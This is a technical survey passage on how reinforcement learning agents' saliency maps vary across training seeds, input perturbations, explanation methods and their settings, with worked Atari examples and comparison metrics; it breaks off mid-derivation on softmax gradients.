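# Stability of reinforcement learning saliency maps across training seeds and input perturbations

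## Agent saliency maps and what can make them change

A saliency map scores each pixel or other feature of a neural network's input by how much it affects a chosen output of the network. Drawn over the input as a heatmap, it gives a quick picture of which regions matter. Researchers first made saliency maps for image classifiers and now also make them for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to act in an environment. The usual test bed is old Atari video games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A researcher hopes to tell from the map whether a Breakout agent relies on the ball and the paddle or on some irrelevant marking at the edge of the screen.

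The saliency map for a frame may change when researchers retrain the same kind of agent from a different random seed, alter a few pixels of the frame, or change a setting in the method that produces the map. Only some of these changes are informative about the agent, and identifying them requires some knowledge of what the agent computes.

### What an Atari agent computes

At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. In an Atari game the observation is the picture on the screen and the reward is the change in score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design on seven Atari games. They converted the 210 × 160 colour screen to grey, shrank it, cropped an 84 × 84 square around the playing area and stacked the last four of these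 squares, so the network's input was 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. Stacking gives the network information about velocity. As the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a single frame shows where the Pong ball is but not which way it is going.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

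The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to action probabilities. The state value $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides the mainstream algorithms into value-based ones, where the network estimates Q-values and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and policy-based ones, which adjust the policy directly. Many agents in the saliency literature are actor-critics, whose network has a policy output (the actor) and a state-value output (the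 critic). The actor produces one raw score per action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Any of these numbers can be the target output, the number that a saliency map explains. The choice of target matters because an alien worth many points may strongly affect the state value but have no effect on the agent's choice between left and right.

The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run. In the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, the network starts with random weights, the agent takes random actions (always at first, one time in ten after a million frames), and each weight update uses a random batch of 32 remembered transitions. A different seed changes all of these at once.

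### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how steeply the target output rises or falls as each pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the method for image classifiers, starting with a simple case in which the score for a class is linear in the image, $S(I) = w^{T}I + b$. If one pixel has weight 3 and another has weight 1, the same change in value moves the score three times as much for the first pixel as for the second. The size of each weight therefore measures the importance of its pixel.

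A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a straight-line approximation will do:

$$S(I) \approx w^{T}I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

To compute the map, one runs the image forward through the network, back-propagates from the score to the pixels with the weights fixed, and takes the absolute value of each derivative. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels. Each map requires a single backward pass. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the common complaint that raw maps of this kind tend to be noisy.

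For agents, the same construction is usually called a Jacobian map, after the table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) computed two of these maps for a network with separate streams for the state value and the advantage. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average. One map was $|\nabla_s V(s)|$ and the other was $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)|$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map showed little until a car was directly ahead.

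### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map comes from damaging part of the observation and recording how the output changes. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this to image classifiers with a grey patch: as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) recounts, they plotted the probability of the correct class against the position of the patch. A grey patch hides information, but it also adds some, since it brings its own colour and edges. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred the frame locally instead. Their altered frame, with the damage centred on pixel $(i,j)$, is

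$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \bigl(1 - M(i,j)\bigr) + A(I_t,\sigma_A) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma_A = 3$. (This $A$ is not the advantage.) The mask $M(i,j)$ is a bell-shaped bump with values between 0 and 1, centred on $(i,j)$ with variance 25, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting image is blurred around $(i,j)$ and matches the original frame a little way off.

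The network then runs on both versions. Write $I_{1:t}$ for the frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same sequence with the damage in the last frame. Policy and value get separate scores:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\|^2$$

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

The symbol $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, which Greydanus and colleagues preferred to the probabilities because they gave sharper maps. To save time, they scored only every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result. For their 80 × 80 frames, this gives a 16 × 16 grid, which requires 256 blurred copies per map. Their agents received one frame at a time and stored information about earlier frames in a recurrent memory, so these maps cover only the current frame, not the memory.

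Gradient and occlusion maps are closely related mathematically. For a small change, the shift in the output is roughly the gradient times the change in the pixels, and Greydanus and colleagues describe their occlusion score as the squared size of a gradient taken only in the direction of the blur. The maps can therefore disagree about the same network. Blurring plain black background doesn't change the pixels, so the occlusion score there is zero however steep the gradient is.

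### One Pong frame through both methods

Imagine a frame of Pong in which the ball is approaching the agent's paddle. With the logit of "up" as the target output, one forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient map a derivative for each of the 6,400 pixels. If the derivative at one pixel of the ball is −0.8, brightening that pixel by 0.01 would lower the logit by about 0.008, and the map records the absolute value, 0.8, at that pixel.

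The occlusion method centres a blur on the ball, leaving a faint smudge, and runs the network again. In a made-up example with three actions, the logits change from 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 to 1.4, 0.9 and −1.0, while the state value falls from 0.80 to 0.78. The policy score is ½(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26 and the value score is ½(0.02²) = 0.0002, so on this frame the ball would matter to the choice of action but hardly at all to the value. The method then moves the blur five pixels and repeats the calculation.

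Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Surprisingly, while the ball was approaching the agent, the saliency was almost entirely on the agent's own paddle, with very little on the ball. Just after the kill shot, it was entirely around the ball. They suggest that the ball and opponent move deterministically, so the agent can play a memorised sequence without tracking them. That may well be right, but Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object to inferring strategies from saliency maps without a further experiment.

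Two other methods are often used on agents. SARFA, introduced in *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), gives a feature a high score only if perturbing it specifically hurts the chosen action without changing the balance among the other actions. Its score is the harmonic mean $2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$, where $\Delta p$ is the drop in the chosen action's share of a softmax over the Q-values, and $K$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the shares of the remaining actions shift relative to one another. In one of the paper's chess positions, removing the white queen lowers the value of every move about equally, so earlier methods highlight the queen and SARFA does not. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the main method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), distributes the output score backward, layer by layer,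 until every pixel has a portion, using rules that keep the total constant.

### What can make a map change

It helps to write down everything a map depends on:

$$m = E(\pi_\theta,\, x;\, c,\, \omega)$$

An agent's saliency map depends on the explanation method $E$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with its trained weights $\theta$, the observation $x$, the settings $c$ (including the target output) and any random numbers $\omega$ that the method draws. If all of these are fixed, the map stays the same apart from hardware rounding, so any other change in the map must come from a change in at least one of them.

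The saliency map of a frame can change with the method, such as gradients or occlusion, and with the method's settings, such as the blur used in occlusion. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) count this dependence on settings among the biggest drawbacks of maps made by altering the input, and they note that people often tune the settings by hand until the map looks reasonable. Some methods also sample at random, as SmoothGrad does when it averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a frame. Method noise is the variation between maps when only this sampling changes.

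Input sensitivity is how much the map changes when the observation changes slightly and the policy stays fixed. Larger changes to the frame can also have a large effect on the map. Atrey and colleagues took a Breakout frame in which strong saliency surrounded a tunnel through the bricks, then mirrored the brick pattern left to right. With the same network and saliency method, the saliency did not reappear around the tunnel in its new position.

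*Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who tamper with an agent's observations or trained weights to make its saliency map misleading.

**The trained weights** differ from seed to seed and change over the course of a single run. Greydanus and colleagues saved their agents every ten million frames of training and found that early Breakout maps were unfocused, while later ones highlighted the ball, the paddle and the place where the agent would tunnel. Showing every network the same frames isolates the effect of the weights, which is why Beylier and colleagues compute their saliency profiles on a fixed set of frames throughout training.

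### Why agents are harder than classifiers

Two image classifiers trained from different seeds can still learn from the same labelled pictures. Two agents do not share their data, because each run gathers its own. Mnih and colleagues give a simple case: if the best-looking action at some stage of training is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate what the network learns from next, and if the preference flips to the right, the data flip with it. Even the targets move. A classifier's labels stand fixed before training begins, whereas in Q-learning the numbers that the network should match depend on the network's own earlier weights. A small accident early in one run can therefore put it on a different course from its sibling, with different screens behind it by the end. (The memory of past transitions smooths this within a run, but each run has its own memory.)

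An agent's actions still affect its observations after training, whereas a classifier's output has no effect on the next image. Two policies that start from the same state may therefore soon receive different frames, and comparing their saliency maps then mixes differences in weights with differences in observations. Showing both policies the same frames fixes this, but some of those frames may be ones that one policy would never reach on its own.

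A frame of Pong also usually has no correct label to check against, as a photograph of a robin does, and the reward that would settle whether a move was good can arrive thousands of steps later. Huber and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no test sets either, so whoever evaluates a map has to pick states from the stream of play. They add that a Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is. The state's share can be far larger. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, against an average state value of about 15. A map of the winning Q-value in such a game could mostly show what makes the situation good and obscure the reasons for the action.

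### When two maps differ

If two agents play equally well but their saliency maps of the same frame disagree, the explanation method may have produced the difference, or the policies may rely on different things.

Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps on agents with a known difference. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. For one group of agents, the hints encoded the move that a strong expert would most probably make, and for a control group they were random. Both groups trained to imitate the expert, and all the agents ended up scoring at or above human baselines. The experimenters could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games. The team could be sure this difference was real because they had introduced its cause. When two ordinary agents differ only in their training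 seed, there is no such known cause, so mismatched maps could reflect either different policies or an unstable saliency method.

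## Measuring how much two saliency maps agree

Most of the available scores for comparing saliency maps come from work on image classifiers and human gaze, and they often give conflicting results. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues applied eight metrics to eight models that predict where people look, and the ranking of the models changed with the metric.

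A row of six pixels is enough to show the problem. The ball covers pixels 3 and 4. Map A puts all its saliency on pixel 3 and map B puts all of it on pixel 4:

$$A = (0,0,1,0,0,0), \qquad B = (0,0,0,1,0,0)$$

These maps are a complete mismatch by most of the usual scores, although anyone who wants to know whether both agents rely on the ball would call them a match.

### Pixel-by-pixel scores

Pearson correlation measures how closely the values of one map follow a straight-line function of the values of the other:

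$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)(B_i-\bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)^2}}$$

Both means are 1/6. The numerator is −1/6 and each sum of squared deviations is 5/6, so the correlation is −0.2. Doubling every value in one map would not change the correlation.

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, with tied pixels sharing their average rank. It is also −0.2 here. Because it depends only on the order of the values, squaring every value in a non-negative map doesn't change it, which is useful when comparing a method that squares its scores with one that doesn't.

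Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ most salient pixels that two maps have in common, $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$. For A and B, top-1 overlap is 0. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that under such scores a shift of one pixel counts as a complete mismatch. Their alternative counts a pixel as matched if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. With $w=1$, the overlap of A and B rises from 0 to 1. They tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing, comparing maps from before and after an attack on the image. Ordinary overlap was near 40%, and overlap with $w=1$ was above 90%. Some of that gain may come from chance matches, because they used the top 100 pixels of images that have only 784, and 100 scattered pixels plus their neighbours could cover nearly the whole image.

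Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from the study of image quality. It compares two pictures in luminance, contrast and structure, as *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) describes it, usually in small windows whose scores are then averaged:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean within the window, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM captures local texture but not which object it belongs to.

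### Maps as distributions

If the values are non-negative, one can divide a map by its total and treat it as a probability distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then $\sum_i A_i \log(A_i/B_i)$. For the two ball maps it is infinite, because B is zero wherever A is not. Adding a small constant to every pixel makes it finite, but the result then depends on the constant. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) notes that this divergence penalises very sparse maps, and maps of Atari frames are often sparse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it averages each map's divergence from the mean of the two. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit, and for A and B it is 1 bit.

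Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of saliency moved times the distance it travels. A slight shift in saliency therefore gives a smaller value than a move across the screen. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) uses this measure to check classifier maps against a known answer.

### Object share

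Object share is the fraction of a map's total saliency that falls on one named object:

$$\text{share}(o) = \frac{\sum_{i \in o} |m_i|}{\sum_i |m_i|}$$

The ball's share of the saliency is 1 in both A and B. A third map, C, has all its saliency on pixel 6, which is off the ball.

| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 1 bit | 1 bit |
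| Earth mover's distance | 1 pixel | 3 pixels |
| Ball's object share in each map | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Correlation, overlap and Jensen–Shannon divergence have the same values whether the saliency shifts within the ball or off it. Earth mover's distance differs between the two cases here, but it wouldn't if the ball were touching the paddle, because a one-pixel shift could then move the saliency from one object to the other.

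For agents, Beylier and colleagues sum saliency over labelled objects to build what they call hierarchical attention profiles. A close counterpart for image classifiers is the Energy Game, which measures the portion of the attribution inside the labelled object's bounding box. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses it to test localisation.

The measure has its own drawbacks. Someone must label the objects, and saliency on anything unlabelled can't be assigned to an object. The measure also ignores where saliency falls within an object, so an agent that uses the leading edge of the paddle gets the same number as one that uses its centre. Large objects also get more saliency by chance. In the six-pixel row, a uniform map gives the ball a share of 2/6, or 0.33, so a share means little unless it is compared with the object's share of the area.

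### What happens to a map before scoring

**Normalisation** removes the overall amount of saliency. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, scaled classifier maps to the range −1 to 1, while *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the weights sum to one. Either method could make the ball look equally important in the policy and value maps of the made-up Pong frame, where its scores were 0.26 and 0.0002. Normalisation does not affect Pearson and Spearman correlation, which already ignore the overall amount, but it can greatly change the Euclidean distance between maps. For example, (0,0,4,4,0,0) and (0,0,1,1,0,0) are 4.2 apart before normalisation and identical after it.

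Taking **absolute values** tends to raise agreement. If one map has +1 and −1 on the two ball pixels and another has −1 and +1, their correlation is −1, but it becomes +1 after taking absolute values. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) compared an image classifier's gradient maps before and after its last layer was randomised. The average rank correlation was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without them. Most agent maps are already unsigned when compared, because gradient maps usually record absolute derivatives and the occlusion scores of Greydanus and colleagues are squares.

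**Smoothing** can raise one score while lowering another. Averaging each pixel of A and B with its immediate neighbours spreads A evenly over pixels 2 to 4 and B over pixels 3 to 5. Their correlation rises from −0.2 to 0.33, but the ball's share in each map falls from 1 to 0.67. Occlusion maps are already smoothed by the width of the blur and the coarse grid of scores, so they will tend to correlate better than raw gradient maps for reasons unrelated to the agents.

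**Blank backgrounds** usually make two maps appear to agree more than they do. If one map gives the two ball pixels saliencies of 2 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 2, the correlation on those pixels alone is −1. It rises to 0.71 when the four blank pixels are included, and would be 0.80 in an 80 × 80 frame that is otherwise blank, only because both maps are zero on the background. SSIM is worse affected, because its formula gives exactly 1 for any window in which both maps are zero. If two maps of such a frame differ only on a pair of adjacent pixels, about 30 of the 5,776 possible 5 × 5 windows contain either pixel, and the average SSIM would be 0.995 even if all 30 scored 0. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM only on photographs, partly to avoid the artificial structure of digit images, which Atari frames resemble more than they resemble photographs.

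Müller, Toborek and colleagues found the choice of score just as important when they compared networks trained from different initial weights on text and tables. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), top-k measures and Euclidean distances gave very different results in nearly all cases, and which showed more disagreement depended on the data and the explanation method. The researchers advise against relying on either alone. For agents, a sensible pair is object share, which is close to the question people usually ask, and a correlation over the non-blank pixels, which detects changes within objects.

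### Scores for input sensitivity

The usual scores for input sensitivity are based on the largest change in the map that a small change in the input can produce. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the size of the change in the input. Writing $E(x)$ for the map of input $x$, their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

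Finding the maximum requires a search, which they limited to 200 map computations per input, or 40 for the slowest methods. They also define a version that takes less computation, in which $x'$ must be another example from the data set. They say there is no ideal value, so they use the number only to compare methods.

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|E(x')-E(x)\|$$

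Maximum sensitivity can never exceed the true local Lipschitz value times $r$. The two measures can still behave very differently for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The gradient of one such unit is 0 at −0.001 and 1 at +0.001, so the map changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 500. As the two points approach zero from opposite sides, this ratio grows without limit while maximum sensitivity stays at 1.

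Published values of maximum sensitivity are hard to compare because papers calculate it differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scales each map to unit length and uses 50 random perturbations with a radius of 0.1. *FRInGe* (2026) uses ten perturbations of at most 0.02 per pixel and divides by the size of the perturbation, so its version is closer to a Lipschitz estimate. A maximum over random samples can also underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it. Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that returned the same map for every input would score a perfect zero, so a low value doesn't prove that a map is good.

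For agents, the slightly changed inputs should be made by adding a small amount of noise to one frame, rather than by using neighbouring frames of play. The ball moves between frames, so a map that correctly follows it will change pixel by pixel, and the score would count that change as instability. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, would also require the network's output to stay nearly the same.

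### Comparing policies on the same stored frames

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the maps of two policies, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ frames from each one's own play. The difference between their maps splits into two parts:

$$m_1(x_1)-m_2(x_2) = \bigl[m_1(x_1)-m_1(x_2)\bigr] + \bigl[m_1(x_2)-m_2(x_2)\bigr]$$

The first bracket compares one policy on two frames and reflects only the states visited, while the second compares two policies on one frame and reflects only the weights. Using the same stored frames for both policies removes the first bracket.

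Averaging over many frames doesn't remove differences caused by policies visiting different states. For example, two Breakout policies could have identical maps for every frame, with the ball's share of saliency being 0.5 when it is near the paddle and 0.1 when it is behind the bricks. If one policy has the ball near the paddle in 80% of its frames and the other, which tunnels early, in 30%, the average shares over their own play are 0.42 and 0.22. This gap comes entirely from how often the ball is in each place.

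How much this matters in practice is less clear. Beylier and colleagues tried both a fixed set of frames and a set regenerated at each evaluation, and report similar results. But their profiles average over whole objects, which could hide differences that a pixel-level score would show.

A shared set of frames also has biases, which depend on how the frames are chosen. Taking equal numbers of frames from each policy's play and reporting the two halves separately at least shows how much the result depends on frames that one policy would never reach. Beylier and colleagues keep only frames in which every object of interest is present and none overlap, which makes labelling unambiguous but may leave out the moment when the ball meets the paddle. Successive frames are nearly identical, so fifty from a single rally provide far less information than fifty independent ones. Agents with a recurrent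 memory also need the same preceding frames, or the comparison still mixes the effects of their weights with the effects of their histories.

The two maps must also explain the same output. Müller and colleagues compared their classifiers only on held-out inputs for which both networks predicted the same label. For agents, the equivalent is to keep only the frames on which both policies choose the same action. This makes the maps comparable but discards the frames where the policies differ most, so it is worth separately comparing maps for one fixed action on those frames.

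### Baselines

A correlation of 0.6 between two agents' maps cannot be interpreted without knowing how strongly unrelated maps correlate. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average rank correlation and SSIM were both within 0.001 of zero. But noise is too low a baseline, because real maps resemble each other for reasons unrelated to training.

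Comparing against maps from untrained networks of the same design is a harder test. Adebayo and colleagues show that in a simple convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at edges, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, as some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation approximately do, also give zero wherever the input is zero, regardless of the weights. Two maps can therefore share edges and zeros even if the networks have learned nothing in common.

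Comparing maps of unrelated frames from the same policy measures the agreement that comes from a fixed screen layout. In Pong, the paddles and the score display stay in roughly the same places, so any two maps that highlight them will correlate. Comparing two runs of the explanation method on the same policy and frame gives the highest score one can reasonably expect, which is below 1 if the method samples at random.

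Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maps of two trained agents correlate at 0.62, maps from pairs of untrained networks at 0.55, maps of unrelated frames at 0.40, and repeated maps of one agent at 0.98. The trained agents' correlation is only 0.07 higher than the untrained networks', while the correlation between repeated maps is 0.43 higher, so 0.62 is weaker agreement than it seems on its own.

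## Variation caused by the explanation method and its settings

Two saliency maps of the same policy on the same frame can differ because the explanation method used different random numbers or different settings. Averaging over more samples reduces the random variation but not the variation from settings, because changing the blur width or target output changes what the map measures.

### Sampling error

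Plain gradient maps and blur-based occlusion maps use no random numbers, so repeating them gives the same result. RISE and LIME both rely on sampling. RISE multiplies the frame by many random masks, each of which blacks out some regions, and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. In the form that Huber and colleagues used on Atari agents, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

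$$\hat S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $p$ is the chance that a mask leaves a given region visible, $M_i(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $i$ at the pixel, and $q(I\odot M_i)$ is the Q-value of the chosen action on the masked frame. The score is an average of $N$ independent terms, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, so its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ and halving that error takes four times as many masks.

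A hypothetical network whose Q-value is 15 whichever regions are black should have a uniform map, because nothing in the frame affects its output. With $p = 0.5$, and treating masks as all-or-nothing, each term is 30 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it isn't. That makes $\sigma = 15$, so 1,000 masks give a standard error of 0.47. The errors also form patches, because an 8 × 8 mask stretched over an 84 × 84 frame has cells about ten pixels wide, and neighbouring pixels therefore share most of their error. These patches could easily be mistaken for a few salient objects.

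All the noise in this example comes from the large constant, so subtracting 15 from every output before averaging would remove the noise. Real Q-values often contain such a constant because every action's Q-value includes the value of the state.

Now suppose that some regions do matter, and that the true scores vary across the frame with a standard deviation of 0.47, as large as the error from 1,000 masks. If $\tau$ is this true spread, the expected correlation between two independent runs is roughly

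$$r \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N} = \frac{N}{N+1000}$$

Two RISE runs on the same policy with 1,000 masks each would correlate at 0.5. The correlation would rise to 0.75 with 3,000 masks, 0.9 with 9,000, and 0.98 with 49,000. Huber and colleagues chose 1,000 masks, which took about 1.5 seconds per map, while 3,000 took about five seconds. Running RISE twice on one policy before comparing two policies would show how much of the disagreement is method noise.

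LIME divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar-looking pixels. It then blacks out random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible. The linear model's weights are the saliency scores. SHAP scores a feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added to subsets of the other features. With 60 superpixels, each one has about $6 \times 10^{17}$ such subsets, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample. With plain random sampling, both methods' errors shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ once the number of samples $N$ is well above the number of superpixels.

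Some random variation doesn't shrink this way. Meaningful Perturbation, a method for image classifiers, searches step by step for the smallest blur that sharply lowers the class score. Users often start the search from a random mask, and different starting masks can lead to different results. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that the method's maps changed with the seed.

### Settings that more samples cannot fix

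As $N$ grows, a RISE map converges, but the result depends on the size of the masks, on $p$, and on the choice of black as the fill. Bansal and colleagues compared the effects of seeds and settings using 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. They scored each map by inserting its most salient pixels into a blank image and recording how fast the class probability rose. For LIME, the standard deviation of the average score was 130.5 times as large when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed.

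That ratio overstates the difference for a single photograph. Averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks independent random noise by a factor of about 42 but doesn't shrink a shift that a setting causes in every photograph. For one photograph, the ratio could be as low as about 3. Seed variation is therefore a real concern when reading an individual heatmap, even though it matters little for a benchmark average.

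**Patch size** clearly affects occlusion maps. Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black image and slid square patches over it. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because the classifier still recognised the ball with a small piece missing. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches gave a salient region bigger than the ball.

The second error is more likely in Atari, where a ball may cover only a few pixels. Suppose that a policy depends only on a ball of 2 × 2 pixels and that covering any part of it changes the output by the same amount. Suppose also that the method records each score at the centre of the patch. A patch one pixel wide then gives the ball an object share of 1. A 3 × 3 patch touches the ball from 16 positions, but only 4 of them are centred on the ball, so the share falls to 4/16, or 0.25. For a 5 × 5 patch it is 4/36, or 0.11, which could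 be mistaken for evidence that the agent mostly ignores the ball.

Even tiny changes to a setting can affect some scores. When Bansal and colleagues changed the size of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel either way, the maps had a structural similarity close to 1, but their score for locating the object varied by about 10% of its mean on the two ordinary classifiers.

Segmentation fixes the shapes in a LIME map before the network runs. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so if the ball and some background fall in one superpixel, the map can't separate them. LIME maps of the same frame also share the same hard edges whatever the policy, which raises their agreement on any measure sensitive to edges.

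**Blur radius** can change how two networks compare. Bansal and colleagues increased the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation for an ordinary classifier and for one trained to be robust to small adversarial changes to its input. The ordinary network's maps tended to become noisier and sparser, while the robust network's became smoother and more localised. A fair comparison requires the same settings for both networks, but here the apparent difference between them would still depend on which radius the researcher picked.

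### The target output

The choice of target output can produce different saliency maps for two policies that act identically. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a pixel on the left of the screen and $x_2$ the brightness of one on the right. Policy A has logits $x_1$ for "left" and $x_2$ for "right". Policy B adds $5x_2$ to both, giving $x_1 + 5x_2$ for "left" and $6x_2$ for "right". A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the difference is $x_1 - x_2$ for both policies, so their action probabilities are the same for every input.

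| Target output | Policy A: scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Policy B: scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the left logit | 1, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Gradient of left logit minus right logit | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient of the probability of left, at $x_1 = x_2$ | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| Occlusion score over both logits, each pixel dimmed by 0.1 | 0.005, 0.005 | 0.005, 0.305 |

In a gradient map of the left logit, policy A would appear to ignore the right-hand pixel and policy B would appear to depend on it most. The last row of the table gives the occlusion score of Greydanus and colleagues, which is half the squared length of the change in the logit vector. For policy B, dimming $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers the logits by 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a score of ½(0.25 + 0.36) = 0.305. This score is 61 times the score for $x_1$, although the two pixels have equal and opposite effects on the choice.

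Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding any function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit of a classifier adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. They conclude that an individual logit means nothing on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier altered so that its logits depend strongly on units in one corner of the last pooling layer. This radically changes the heatmap for a logit but does not change the probabilities or the heatmap for a probability.

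This can happen without anyone tampering with the network. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training through a softmax does not constrain how a shared shift in the logits relates to the image. Two training runs could therefore end with different shifts. Lerma and Lucas (2023) raise this possibility in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, but they argue it mathematically and do not measure how often it occurs.

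It is a little surprising, then, that logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits may partly encode how likely an image is under each class, so the gradients of the logits pick up the structure of the images. When they trained a network to make this encoding more accurate, its gradient maps became more structured, but its classification accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 78% to 72%. If they are right, a clean-looking logit map may partly show what the images look like rather than what the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

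Explaining the probability instead removes the shared term. With $z_i$ for the logits and $y_i$ for the probabilities, the derivative in Lerma and Lucas can be written as

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

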